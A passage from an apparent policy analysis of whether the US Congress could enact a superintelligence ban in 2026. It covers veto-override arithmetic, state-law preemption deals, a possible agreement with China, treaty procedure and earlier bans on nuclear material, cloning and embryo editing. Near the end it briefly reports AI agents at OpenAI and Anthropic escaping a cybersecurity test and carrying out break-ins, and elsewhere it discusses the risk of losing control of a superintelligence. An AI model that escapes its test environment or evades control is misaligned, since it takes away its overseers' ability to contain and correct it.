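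This is a change from September, when Trump told a technology conference by phone that "the robots will not be taking over." Asking for auditors suggests that the administration thinks the danger is at least partly real. But the accord could make a veto easier to defend, because Trump can argue that a law is unnecessary if the companies meet the deadlines. Democrats can cite any missed deadlines in hearings as evidence that voluntary promises don't work.

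Some of Trump's allies already want stronger restrictions on AI. Bannon signed the 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence, and Hawley wants compulsory testing. Other conservatives object mainly to federal interference with states. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, once Trump's press secretary, organized Republican governors against the 2025 attempt to suspend state AI laws. Florida governor Ron DeSantis pointed out in December 2025 that an executive order cannot preempt state legislation.

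Most of these dissenters have not called for a federal ban, and Trump's rhetoric hardly changed after the election. Claims Journal reported that he said on 6 November he would work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI.

### The argument for dominance and the critics' reply

The White House argued that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. In *White House Unveils America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio said winning the AI race is "non-negotiable" because American prosperity and security depend on it. On this view, a domestic ban would leave the United States relying on systems built by a rival.

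Leading in AI may also help with safety. According to the Action Plan, adversaries will probably soon have models with the same dangers as American ones. If so, the leading country finds the problems first and has time to prepare defenses. Supporters of a ban need to address this argument, since a country that stops building frontier systems also learns less about them.

Trump and his advisers also question the motives of those raising the alarm about AI, which is a less persuasive argument. Trump has asked why executives would seek regulation that could cripple their own companies. David Sacks, an influential adviser on AI, blames the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex." Executives may well exaggerate for commercial reasons, but their motives don't affect whether engineers can control a superintelligence.

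Critics reply that winning is worth nothing if the winner cannot control what it has built. In Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), Jason Blazakis warns that people could create a superintelligence they cannot control. He cites Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that building such a system before learning how to control it could cause human extinction. If they are right, the danger is the same whether the first developer is American or Chinese.

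The dispute therefore depends on how likely developers are to control a superintelligence and how much rushing lowers that chance. Suppose a careful American program has a 60% chance of finishing first and a 90% chance of controlling its system, while an all-out program has an 80% chance of finishing first but only a 60% chance of control. The careful program would produce a controlled American superintelligence 54% of the time (0.6 × 0.9), and the all-out program 48% of the time (0.8 × 0.6). On these invented numbers, even someone who cares only about American dominance should prefer the careful program. If the all-out program had an 80% chance of control, its figure would rise to 64%, making it the better choice for that person.

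This reasoning supports testing or a pause more directly than a permanent ban, which would give up all the benefits of winning the race. A ban makes more sense if superintelligence is very unlikely to be controlled at any speed of development, or if failure would be so terrible that even a small chance of it is unacceptable. Trump denies both. Basu also notes that the idea of a race suits Trump because it offers a contest that America is winning, huge construction projects, a rising stock market and experts to defy. Evidence about the technology alone may not change his mind.

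### Counting votes for an override

A vetoed bill goes back to the chamber where it began, with the President's objections. If two-thirds of those voting there pass it again, it goes to the other chamber, where it also needs two-thirds to become law. If every member votes, 146 representatives or 34 senators are enough to uphold a veto.

| Full attendance, all Democrats in favor | House | Senate |
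|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | 290 | 67 |
| Democratic caucus | 259 to 262 | 56 |
| Republicans needed | 28 to 31 | 11 |
| Share of Republicans | 16% to 18% | 25% |

The House ranges depend on the three undecided seats. An override would probably be harder than these numbers imply, because they assume that every Democrat votes for a ban, which is very unlikely. If 44 House Democrats voted no, as many as opposed the 2009 climate bill, a caucus of 259 would supply 215 votes and supporters would need 75 Republicans.

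An override would be harder still in the Senate. In the favorable case for ending debate, 50 members of the Democratic caucus support a ban, and an override would also need 17 Republicans, or 39% of them. With 38 members of the caucus in favor, it would need 29 Republicans, and with 20 in favor, it would need 47, three more than there are.

Absences can help an override but not a vote to end debate. An override needs two-thirds of the members who vote, so every three absences lower the requirement by about two votes. If all 56 Democrats voted to override and 16 Republicans stayed away, the Democrats would be exactly two-thirds of the 84 senators voting. A Republican who privately favored a ban could help by missing the vote, which might be safer than openly opposing Trump.

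Supporters would also have to pass the bill early enough to avoid a pocket veto. If Congress adjourns before the President's ten days to consider a bill are up and he doesn't sign it, the bill dies and Congress cannot override him. A bill that reached Trump in the last days of the 120th Congress could fail this way, even with more than two-thirds support in both chambers.

### How often Congress overrides a veto

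Congress rarely overrides vetoes. According to official Senate counts, it overrode 112 of almost 2,600 vetoes from 1789 to January 2025, or about 4%. Excluding the 1,066 pocket vetoes, the rate is about 7%.

| President | Vetoes | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Bill Clinton | 37 | 2 |
| George W. Bush | 12 | 4 |
| Barack Obama | 12 | 1 |
| Donald Trump, first term | 10 | 1 |
| Joe Biden | 13 | 0 |

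Congress has overridden only one of Trump's vetoes. In December 2020, he vetoed a defense bill, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The House overrode him by 322 to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13. The precedent is encouraging for anyone who hopes to put AI rules in a defense bill, but members were voting to save military pay and programs that already had wide support. Adding a superintelligence ban to such a bill would give Republicans a reason to back the veto.

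More recently, in January 2026, the House failed to override Trump's vetoes of two bills that Congress had passed without significant opposition, one about a Colorado water pipeline and the other about land for a Florida tribe. The votes were 248 to 177 and 236 to 188, both well short of two-thirds. Republicans who would not defy Trump on these bills are unlikely to defy him on AI, which is at the center of his economic policy. The larger Democratic majority reduces the number of Republicans needed for an override, but each would still face the same pressure to side with Trump.

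Congress has occasionally overridden a popular President on a major issue. In 1986 it enacted sanctions against South Africa over Ronald Reagan's veto, by 313 to 83 in the House and 78 to 21 in the Senate, even though Republicans controlled the Senate. Opponents of apartheid had campaigned for years in churches, universities and city governments, and many Republicans had come to see Reagan's position as indefensible. The campaign for a superintelligence ban is much younger and has no known Republican sponsor in Congress.

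Presidents often sign bills they oppose when Congress has the votes to override a veto, so the record of overrides understates the power of a two-thirds majority. In 2017 Trump signed sanctions against Russia that he called seriously flawed, after they passed by 419 to 3 in the House and 98 to 2 in the Senate. In 2025 he signed the bill to release the Epstein files after long resisting it. Supporters of a ban may therefore not need to override a veto, but they would need enough votes to make an override credible.

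### Which threshold decides the outcome

As long as Trump opposes a ban, the two-thirds vote needed to override a veto matters more than the filibuster, because any group of 67 senators can also supply the 60 votes needed to end debate. Democrats could abolish the filibuster and pass a ban with 51 votes, but with full attendance they would still be 16 votes short of overriding a veto.

The Republicans needed under each set of rules, if the whole Democratic caucus supports a ban, are:

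| Situation | House Republicans | Senate Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| President opposes the ban | 28 to 31 | 11 |
| President supports it, filibuster remains | 0 | 4 |
| President supports it, no filibuster | 0 | 0 |

If the President favored a ban, the 60-vote rule would be the main obstacle, and changing it would become worthwhile. But an election can't put such a President in office before January 2029, and Democrats might no longer have 56 senators by then. Trump leaving office earlier would probably not help, since Vice President JD Vance has said that onerous regulation could paralyze AI development.

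Trump could also change his position. Another disaster or a deal with China might persuade him. He has already moved from dismissing the danger to asking companies for audits. Supporters of a ban could make supporting one easier for him by letting the White House take credit and keeping the enforcing agency under his control.

### Trading state laws for federal limits

Trump wants Congress to pass a federal law overriding state AI laws, and after January it cannot pass without Democratic votes. Democrats could offer to preempt some state laws in return for compulsory testing, power to block dangerous models, or a narrow ban on superintelligence. The first draft of the Frontier Act included a similar trade, and Cruz and Klobuchar sought one in talks that have stalled.

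Democrats have good reasons for caution. State laws would stop applying as soon as preemption took effect, but the federal limits would depend on Trump's appointees, who could write weak rules or never finish them. The administration's idea of a reasonable state law has also changed quickly. Five months after promising to respect "prudent laws," Trump ordered his Attorney General to sue states. The order exempts state laws on child safety and data centers from the preemption bill, but not those on frontier safety, which are the closest to a federal ban. Many Republicans also object to preemption, as the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the 2025 provision showed.

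Industry and the White House want a light national standard to replace 50 sets of state rules, but they worry that a future Democratic administration could use the same law to impose strict rules. States could also try to get around preemption by regulating AI through consumer protection or liability law. Companies might then face both strict federal limits and state regulation.

Republicans do not agree among themselves on the terms of a deal. Senator Marsha Blackburn published her own draft, the Trump America AI Act, two days before the White House framework. According to Alston Privacy, her draft largely reflects the framework's priorities but differs on developers' liability, copyright and the law that shields websites from liability for users' posts. Republican negotiators would have to settle those differences before they could offer Democrats a common position.

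Careful drafting could reduce some of the distrust:

- Preemption could begin only when the federal safety rules take effect, so delay would cost the industry something.
- State attorneys general could enforce the federal law, as they already do with some federal privacy laws.
- Both the preemption and the federal limits could expire on the same date unless Congress renewed them.
- If a court struck down the federal limits, the preemption could end automatically.

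Without the last of these, AI companies could accept the bargain, challenge the ban as unconstitutionally vague, and keep their protection from state laws if they won.

Such a trade seems more likely to produce compulsory testing than a ban. Trump could present compulsory testing as a stronger version of his accord, but he could not easily sign a ban while saying America must win the AI race. He might find it easier to accept a ban limited to systems far beyond today's, because it would cost the companies little at first. Democrats would then have to decide whether to give up state laws that restrict developers now in exchange for a ban that would restrict nobody for years.

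## Linking a ban to an agreement with China

Trading away state laws might win over the White House, but it would not address the concern that China will build superintelligence even if the United States bans it. This is probably the most common objection in Congress, and it applies even to a narrow, well-drafted ban. Some people who agree that superintelligence is dangerous therefore want a deal with China before any limits at home.

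### Would China go on?

Congress often discusses AI as a contest with China. In January 2026, a witness told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that myths were leading policymakers toward "a losing path," according to FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026). *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that members of both parties supported keeping the American lead at a hearing in June. A member who wants to keep that lead can believe that superintelligence is dangerous and still vote against a ban.

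The objection to a ban in only one country is that it would not remove the danger, because a Chinese superintelligence could escape human control as easily as an American one. China would also gain the military and economic advantages that Trump wants for the United States.

Both claims assume that Chinese developers can build superintelligence without American help. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, accuses them of illicitly distilling American models, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones. If they rely on this, a halt in the United States would slow China too, though probably not stop it. Trump said in September that the United States leads China "by a lot." A large lead could last through a pause of some months, but not through a permanent ban.

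When Casar released his bill, he acknowledged to reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement, according to Roll Call. He replied with his objection to voluntary commitments, which has little bearing on what China would do. His fuller answer is to act at home and negotiate at the same time. Five days before releasing the bill, he signed a letter asking the administration to hold talks with China on AI.

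People who would ban superintelligence only if China does too can promise that a ban won't make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. But their approach lets the Chinese government decide whether the United States adopts a ban. It also lets a company that expects no agreement support one without expecting to be restricted by it.

### What the bill says about other countries

According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, the bill would make it American policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world through international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls. The new AI department would work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence. The summary does not make the domestic ban conditional on what other countries do, so it would apply even if every other country refused to join an agreement.

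Congress can declare a policy and pay for negotiators, but it cannot negotiate. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), the Supreme Court said that only the President may negotiate with other countries, and Presidents have often treated instructions from Congress about negotiations as advice. The provision on agreements would therefore oblige Trump to do very little.

Allies matter because a company facing a ban in California could try to move its work to London or Abu Dhabi. Allies also control much of the supply chain for advanced chips. Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, using machines from the Netherlands and Japan.

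Export controls are the part of the bill's foreign policy that Congress can most easily impose by statute, and many Republicans already support them. John Moolenaar of Michigan, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wants to hold China's total AI computing power to 10% of the American level, according to the committee's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*. At that ratio, a training run that would take three months on a given share of American computing power would take 30 months on the same share of China's, if both sides' methods were equally efficient. Moolenaar wants American dominance, but the same limit would also let the United States pause safely for longer.

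Export controls can also make an agreement harder to reach. China wants advanced chips, so selling it more of them is one of the most obvious concessions Trump could offer in return for limits on superintelligence. Before the September summit, Jill Tokuda of Hawaii led House Democrats in asking him not to make that concession, according to Maui Now's *Tokuda urges President Trump to protect America’s AI advantage* (2026). Schumer wanted tighter controls as well. Congress could relax some of the controls once China accepts inspections, but until then the chip limits now in the annual defense bill would leave Trump less to offer.

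### What Congress asked for and what Trump and Xi agreed

Members of Congress sent several letters before Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September 2026. Twenty-nine House Democrats asked on 18 September for shared safety standards and "red lines," a crisis channel, and contact between American and Chinese researchers (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026).

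In a letter led by Van Hollen on 23 September, seventeen Democratic senators asked Trump to seek a formal agreement with China and to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). They compared the task to Soviet-American arms control and wanted a technical way to check compliance. They also said that talks with China should not delay safeguards at home.

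The next day the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a group of House members from both parties, asked in a letter for coordination with China on testing and incident reporting. The letter shows that at least some Republicans want to work with China on AI safety, though it did not propose a pause.

| Request | Who made it | What the summit produced |
|---|---|---|
| A channel for AI emergencies | House Democrats | Agreement to set one up |
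| Coordination on testing | Van Hollen's group, Problem Solvers Caucus | A dialogue due in November |
| Inspections or other verification | Van Hollen's group, Khanna | Nothing announced |
| A mutual pause | Van Hollen's group | Nothing announced |

Both governments published statements on 26 September. They agreed on the channel and the dialogue but made no major breakthrough, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue." The two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" for AI in general, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), so the name does not mean that they plan to discuss systems beyond human control.

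Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover human oversight and how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the planned AI incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

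The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump had told the United Nations in September that he rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He seems to object to worldwide regulation, so a deal between two leaders might still appeal to him. But nothing he and Xi have announced would limit what either country builds, and a channel for reporting accidents is useful mainly to countries that expect to keep building.

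Khanna has done the most in Congress to prepare for a binding agreement. He asked three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, to join American companies in slowing down until safeguards caught up. None replied by his deadline of 22 September. The next day, a congressional hearing examined whether an enforceable agreement with China was possible, according to Prokerala's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026). Khanna then wrote to the companies again, asking whether they would accept independent inspections and telling them that each refusal strengthened the case for a "binding and enforceable AI treaty." Opponents could equally cite the refusals as evidence that China will not stop.

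He also asked American intelligence agencies to assess how well Xi understands the danger and to develop ways of monitoring Chinese laboratories. Before voting on any agreement, senators would want that information to judge whether the United States could catch China cheating.

### Three ways to make an agreement

The United States can enter an international agreement in three main ways:

- **Treaty.** The President submits the text to the Senate, where two-thirds of the senators present must approve it. That means 67 with full attendance. The House does not vote. A treaty also outlasts the Congress that receives it, so the President does not have to submit it again.
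- **Agreement approved by both chambers.** Congress approves the text as it would an ordinary law, with a majority in each chamber and usually 60 senators to end debate. Most large trade deals take this form. So did the SALT I interim agreement of 1972, which froze American and Soviet missile launchers for five years.
- **Executive agreement.** The President acts alone, using powers that come from the Constitution or from earlier laws. Congress does not vote, and the next President can usually withdraw just as easily.

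All three bind the United States as a country, but they do not automatically bind OpenAI or Anthropic. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty is not enforceable as domestic law unless Congress passes a law to carry it out or the treaty itself was meant to take effect directly. Even a treaty that takes effect directly could not impose criminal penalties or fund inspectors, because lawyers generally accept that only Congress can create a federal crime, and spending requires an act of Congress.

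A practical advantage of an agreement approved by both chambers is that Congress can put the approval, the criminal penalties and the inspectors' powers in a single bill, so supporters have to pass only one.

An executive agreement would rely on existing law. Trump could use export law to keep a model from foreign users, as the Commerce Department did with two of Anthropic's models, but he could not make it a crime to train a model in the United States. Congress would still have to pass a ban even if he and Xi agreed to one.

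### From signature to law: the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how long this can take. It forbids countries to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and each member must make these activities crimes under its own law. It also allows international inspectors into private chemical plants as well as military sites.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 January 1993 | The United States signs, a week before President George H. W. Bush leaves office |
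| 23 November 1993 | President Clinton submits the convention to the Senate |
| September 1996 | The Senate postpones a planned vote because supporters lack two-thirds |
| 24 April 1997 | The Senate approves the convention by 74 to 26 |
| 25 April 1997 | The United States ratifies it, four days before it takes effect |
| 23 June 1998 | Clinton vetoes a bill that includes the implementing law |
| 21 October 1998 | The implementing law passes as part of a large spending bill, by 333 to 95 in the House and 65 to 29 in the Senate |

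The process took five years and nine months from signature to implementing law. At that pace, an AI agreement signed in November 2027 would become enforceable against American companies in August 2033. Clinton had no objection to the implementing law, but he vetoed it because Congress had attached it to a measure he opposed, sanctions over Iran's missile program. Inspections of American chemical companies did not begin until 2000.

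The Senate vote is more encouraging. Of the 55 Republicans, 29 joined all 45 Democrats to approve an agreement that a Democratic President wanted. Some opponents argued that hostile governments would stay out or cheat, which is much like today's objection about China. Two proposed conditions would have kept the United States out until Russia and several countries believed to have chemical weapons programs had joined. The Senate removed both before the final vote, and Russia ratified the agreement that November.

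Chemical weapons were easier to give up than advanced AI would be. Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, long before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed, because the weapons were old and the military had little use for them. The chemical industry's main trade association helped with the negotiations and lobbied for approval. AI developers would be giving up what they hope will be their most valuable product. No international body yet has inspectors who know how to detect it.

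*Bond v. United States* (2014) also shows the risk of copying a treaty's language into criminal law. The 1998 law used the convention's very broad definition of a chemical weapon, and prosecutors applied it to a woman who had put irritating chemicals on a romantic rival's door handle and mailbox. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction because Congress had not clearly meant to cover such a local crime. Diplomats often choose broad language so that countries can agree, so Congress would have to make the terms more precise before writing them into a criminal law.

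### Ban first or agreement first

Congress could pass a ban now that takes effect only when China adopts one too. The law could require the President to certify that China has a comparable ban in force and has admitted inspectors. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a tariff law that worked similarly, making certain duties depend on the President's judgment of how other countries treated American goods.

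The alternative is to wait until Trump or a later President reaches an agreement. The table compares the votes required, assuming full attendance and a President who supports the measure.

| Order of action | Votes to begin | Votes after China agrees | Senate Republicans needed if all 56 Democrats agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional ban first | 218 in the House, 60 in the Senate | None | 4 |
| Treaty first, then a law | None | 67 in the Senate, then 218 in the House and 60 in the Senate | 11, then 4 |
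| Agreement first, approved with its law | None | 218 in the House, 60 in the Senate | 4 |
| Executive agreement first, then a law | None | 218 in the House, 60 in the Senate | 4 |

A treaty needs as many senators as a veto override, but Republicans who voted for it would be approving Trump's own deal instead of defying him, so 11 of them might not be hard to find. The main obstacle is that Congress cannot make Trump negotiate. If he never seeks an agreement, the options in the last three rows of the table are useless until 2029. In theory, a conditional ban could pass without his support, but only with two-thirds of both chambers.

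Conditional language might also appeal to more Democrats. Sanders is the only known Senate sponsor of a ban, but 17 senators asked Trump to consider a mutual pause. One of them was Cantwell, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, and she will probably chair the committee that receives the next ban bill. Asking for talks is much easier than voting for a criminal law, so most of the 17 are possible votes at best.

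Passing the ban first would help American negotiators too. After the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, other countries waited almost 18 months for the United States to pass its implementing law. If Congress had already enacted a conditional ban, Chinese officials would know that an agreement could bind American companies as soon as the President certified it.

A conditional ban, however, restricts nobody until China joins. AI companies would have a strong incentive to lobby against certification, and a President who wanted to win the AI race could refuse to certify. Congress could instead start the ban immediately and let it expire after a year unless China had joined. That would put pressure on both governments to negotiate, but for up to a year the ban could restrict the US and not China, which was the original objection. Supporters would probably lose some of the votes that the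 condition had won.

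## Earlier technology bans and the odds of passage

Congress has tried to prohibit technologies before. In 1946 it put nuclear material under a government monopoly. The House voted to ban human cloning in 2001 and again in 2003, but the Senate passed neither bill. Since December 2015, a provision in the yearly spending bills has blocked clinical use of human embryos with genetic edits that would pass to later generations.

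### Nuclear material in 1946

On 3 October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, President Harry Truman called on Congress to pass the May-Johnson atomic energy bill quickly, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Many scientists who had worked on the bomb objected. Congress rejected the bill because it gave the military too much power, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut then sponsored a version that put civilians in charge, and in February Truman (1946) asked him for a law "with utmost speed." The House passed McMahon's bill 265 to 79 on 20 July, according to *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

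Congress spent most of that year arguing about who should run the monopoly. Hardly anyone thought private companies should be free to make plutonium.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put the production, ownership and use of "fissionable material" under federal control. It defined the term as plutonium, enriched uranium and any other material that a new Atomic Energy Commission found could release substantial energy by fission. A laboratory can test whether a metal sample meets that definition, but it has no comparable test for superintelligence.

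The act also cost private business very little, because the commission took over a monopoly that, according to Atomic Archive, the government had already held during the war. A superintelligence ban would cost companies far more.

Rivalry with the Soviet Union helped the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 pass, since a government monopoly made it easier to keep nuclear secrets. The act did not slow American weapons work, and the Atomic Energy Commission built a large arsenal. The act is therefore a better precedent for nationalizing superintelligence than for banning it. A President who wants to win the AI race could accept a government monopoly, but the danger of losing control of a superintelligence would remain.

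The monopoly on reactors lasted only eight years. In 1954, when nuclear power looked commercially promising, Congress let private companies own reactors under license.

### Human cloning, 1997 to 2007

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Members of Congress responded with seven bills to ban human cloning outright, according to *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017). One reached the Senate floor in February 1998, about a week after its introduction. Only 42 senators voted to end debate on whether to take it up, and 54 voted against.

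By 2001 both parties accepted the need to ban reproductive cloning, which aims to produce a baby, but research cloning divided them, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003*. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, scientists create a cloned embryo for its stem cells and never implant it.

| Date | What the House voted on | Result |
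|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2001 | Amendment to allow research cloning | Failed, 178 to 249 |
| 31 July 2001 | Ban on both kinds of cloning | Passed, 265 to 162 |
| 27 February 2003 | Ban on both kinds of cloning | Passed, 241 to 155 |
| 6 June 2007 | Ban on reproductive cloning only | Failed, 204 to 213 |

*Congress shuts door on cloning, but don’t lock it just yet* reports the vote on the 2001 amendment, the Congressional Research Service (2002) reports the vote on the 2001 bill, and the National Catholic Register's *Senate to Take Up Cloning Ban Amid Continuing Adult Stem Cell Success* reports the 2003 vote.

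President George W. Bush backed the Senate version of the total ban in April 2002, while 40 Nobel laureates supported research cloning. A Senate hearing that February was titled "Must We Sacrifice Medical Research in the Name of a Total Ban?" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Human Cloning*, 2002). The Senate never voted on the 2001 bill. In 2003 Sam Brownback of Kansas sponsored a Senate bill to ban both kinds of cloning, and Orrin Hatch of Utah sponsored one to ban only reproductive cloning, but neither side could find 60 votes.

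By 2007 Democrats controlled the House, and their leaders tried to pass the narrower cloning ban. Many of the members who most wanted to outlaw cloning voted against it because it would have let scientists create and destroy cloned embryos.

The arguments were much like today's. Supporters of a total ban said a partial one would be impossible to enforce, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003), while critics said a total ban would hold back medical research. Supporters of the Sanders-Casar bill's precursor clause can argue that once companies have systems that automate AI research, nobody can reliably stop them from taking the last step to superintelligence. Opponents reply, as Castro did, that the clause would block useful technology.

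Congress failed to ban human cloning even though both parties agreed on the core of the ban. This is discouraging because a cloning ban had several advantages that a superintelligence ban lacks. The President wanted to sign it, no company earned much from cloning people, and no rival country was racing to do it.

One difference from the cloning debate favors a superintelligence ban. Many opponents of cloning considered a partial ban worse than none, because they thought it implied approval of destroying embryos. People who want to outlaw dangerous precursors to superintelligence have no similar reason to reject a ban on superintelligence alone, and most would probably accept it as a first step.

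### The embryo-editing rider

A rider is a provision attached to a spending bill, usually to forbid federal spending on something. In April 2015, Chinese researchers published the first study of gene editing in human embryos. By 17 June, the House Appropriations Committee had released a bill with a rider against such work, according to Popular Science's *Lawmakers Move to Ban Funding For Human Embryo Editing*. President Obama signed the final version of the bill on 18 December.

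The rider works because the law already required anyone who wants to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo to get permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a clinical trial. Normally, an application takes effect 30 days after the agency receives it, unless the agency objects. If Congress had only cut off money for reviewing applications, they might have taken effect without review. The rider therefore prevents the agency from receiving these applications and prevents them from taking effect. The spending bill for fiscal year 2027 still contains this language, according to FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1*.

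The rider's definition has caused less trouble than those in the cloning bills. According to Cohen and Adashi (2016), in *The FDA is Prohibited From Going Germline*, the rider covers research in which scientists deliberately create or alter an embryo so that its descendants would inherit the change. But Spivak and colleagues point out that it also interferes with the FDA's work on techniques to prevent mitochondrial disease, a group of serious inherited disorders.

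Riders expire every year but are often hard to remove. In May 2019, a House subcommittee under a new Democratic majority dropped the rider restricting FDA review of embryo gene editing. Two weeks later the full committee restored it by bipartisan agreement, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *What Rider?*. A Chinese scientist had recently announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, and Robert Aderholt, the Alabama Republican who wrote the rider, said editing embryos had "too many unknowns," as Scientific American reported. The committee approved his amendment by voice vote, according to Wagner, in *House Appropriators Include Historic Rider to Restrict Gene Editing Review at FDA*, so members did not have to record their positions.

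A President can block a rider only by vetoing the whole spending bill, which Spivak and colleagues say rarely happens. Riders therefore appeal to supporters of a superintelligence ban who expect the President to veto a standalone bill.

### Why a rider would do little to stop AI today

Nobody needs a federal license to train an AI model in the United States, so Congress has no approval process to shut off. It could forbid agencies to fund or buy superintelligence, but the leading developers rely mainly on private money. Embryo research shows that a funding ban does little to stop privately funded work. Since 1996, another rider, the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, has barred federal money for research that destroys human embryos. In 1998, a Wisconsin laboratory used private funding to isolate the first human embryonic stem cells.

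A carelessly written rider could even make AI less safe. Companies can generally release models unless an official intervenes, so defunding the officials who review models would remove one of the few existing checks.

A licensing law would change this. In early December 2026, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). If it became law, a later spending bill could bar the government from accepting applications for superintelligent systems and prohibit the release of any such system. Together, these provisions would amount to a ban on release, renewed every year. A company could still build the system and use it internally, unless the license also covered those activities.

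A regulator can also block a technology by accident. From 1979, federally funded research on in vitro fertilization needed approval from an ethics board. The board then lost its funding, but the rule stayed in force, so no one could give the required approval. Congress removed the requirement in 1993. The Sanders-Casar bill could have the same effect, because its pause continues until a new department is fully staffed.

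Opponents of a ban could use riders too. Since December 2014, Congress has barred the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state medical marijuana programs, even though federal law prohibited the drug. A future Congress could leave a superintelligence ban in place but forbid agencies to spend money enforcing it.

The table compares the three precedents with a superintelligence ban.

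| | Nuclear monopoly | Cloning bans | Embryo-editing rider | Superintelligence ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry affected | Almost none outside government | Small biotech firms and laboratories | A few clinics and laboratories | Some of the richest US companies |
| State of the technology | Already used in war | Worked in animals | Early experiments on embryos | Not yet built, though possible precursors are on sale |
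| Effect of a rival power | Helped, by favoring secrecy | Little | Helped, because Chinese research caused alarm | Hurts, because of the race with China |
| Agreement on the definition | Strong | Only on cloned babies | Fairly strong | Weak |
| Existing controls | Wartime monopoly | No general license | FDA permission | No general license |
| Result | Law in a year | No law | Law in eight months | Undecided |

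A superintelligence ban compares badly in every row with the two successes. It also shares the main weakness of the cloning bans, which is disagreement over how much to forbid, and a much more powerful industry opposes it.

### How quickly Congress acts after a shock

A disaster could change this, since Congress sometimes legislates very quickly after one.

| Shock | Law | Time to enactment |
|---|---|---|
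| Lehman Brothers fails, 15 September 2008 | Bank rescue, 3 October 2008 | 18 days |
| Terrorist attacks, 11 September 2001 | USA PATRIOT Act, 26 October 2001 | 45 days |
| US press reports on thalidomide, 15 July 1962 | Stricter drug approval, 10 October 1962 | 87 days |
| OpenAI discloses its break-in, 21 July 2026 | None by 5 December 2026 | 137 days so far |

The President wanted a law in each of the first three cases, and officials or members of Congress had proposals ready within days. The thalidomide case is the closest comparison to AI because the resulting law restricted a profitable industry. The drug was a sedative that caused severe birth defects, mostly in other countries, because the FDA had not approved it for sale in the United States. Senator Estes Kefauver had already spent more than a year promoting a drug bill, and the scandal gave him the votes he needed.

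These examples make Congress look more responsive than it is, because shocks that lead to no law are easy to forget. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, a proposal to expand background checks got only 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. A cloning scare also produced no law. When a Massachusetts company announced in November 2001 that it had taken the first steps toward cloning humans, supporters of a ban pushed for an immediate Senate vote, apparently without success, according to National Journal's *Human Cloning Foes Leap Into Action* (2001).

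### Why the July incident had not produced a law by December

Members of Congress unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. But none of the AI bills before Congress had a critical mass of support by mid-September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that week, even after AI company employees warned of disaster.

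The people who controlled the agenda also opposed restrictions. Trump had called the warnings a hoax, and Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies "can self-police." He ruled out a moratorium because he thought the United States would lose its edge to China.

The incident was less shocking than the disasters in the table because nobody died and the models escaped during a cybersecurity test. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic questioned over AI agents escaping tests* reports that Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins by its own agents that month. These made the problem look more widespread but caused no deaths. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites sources who say that even the Senate talks among Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune owed more to a researcher's resignation from Anthropic than to the hack.

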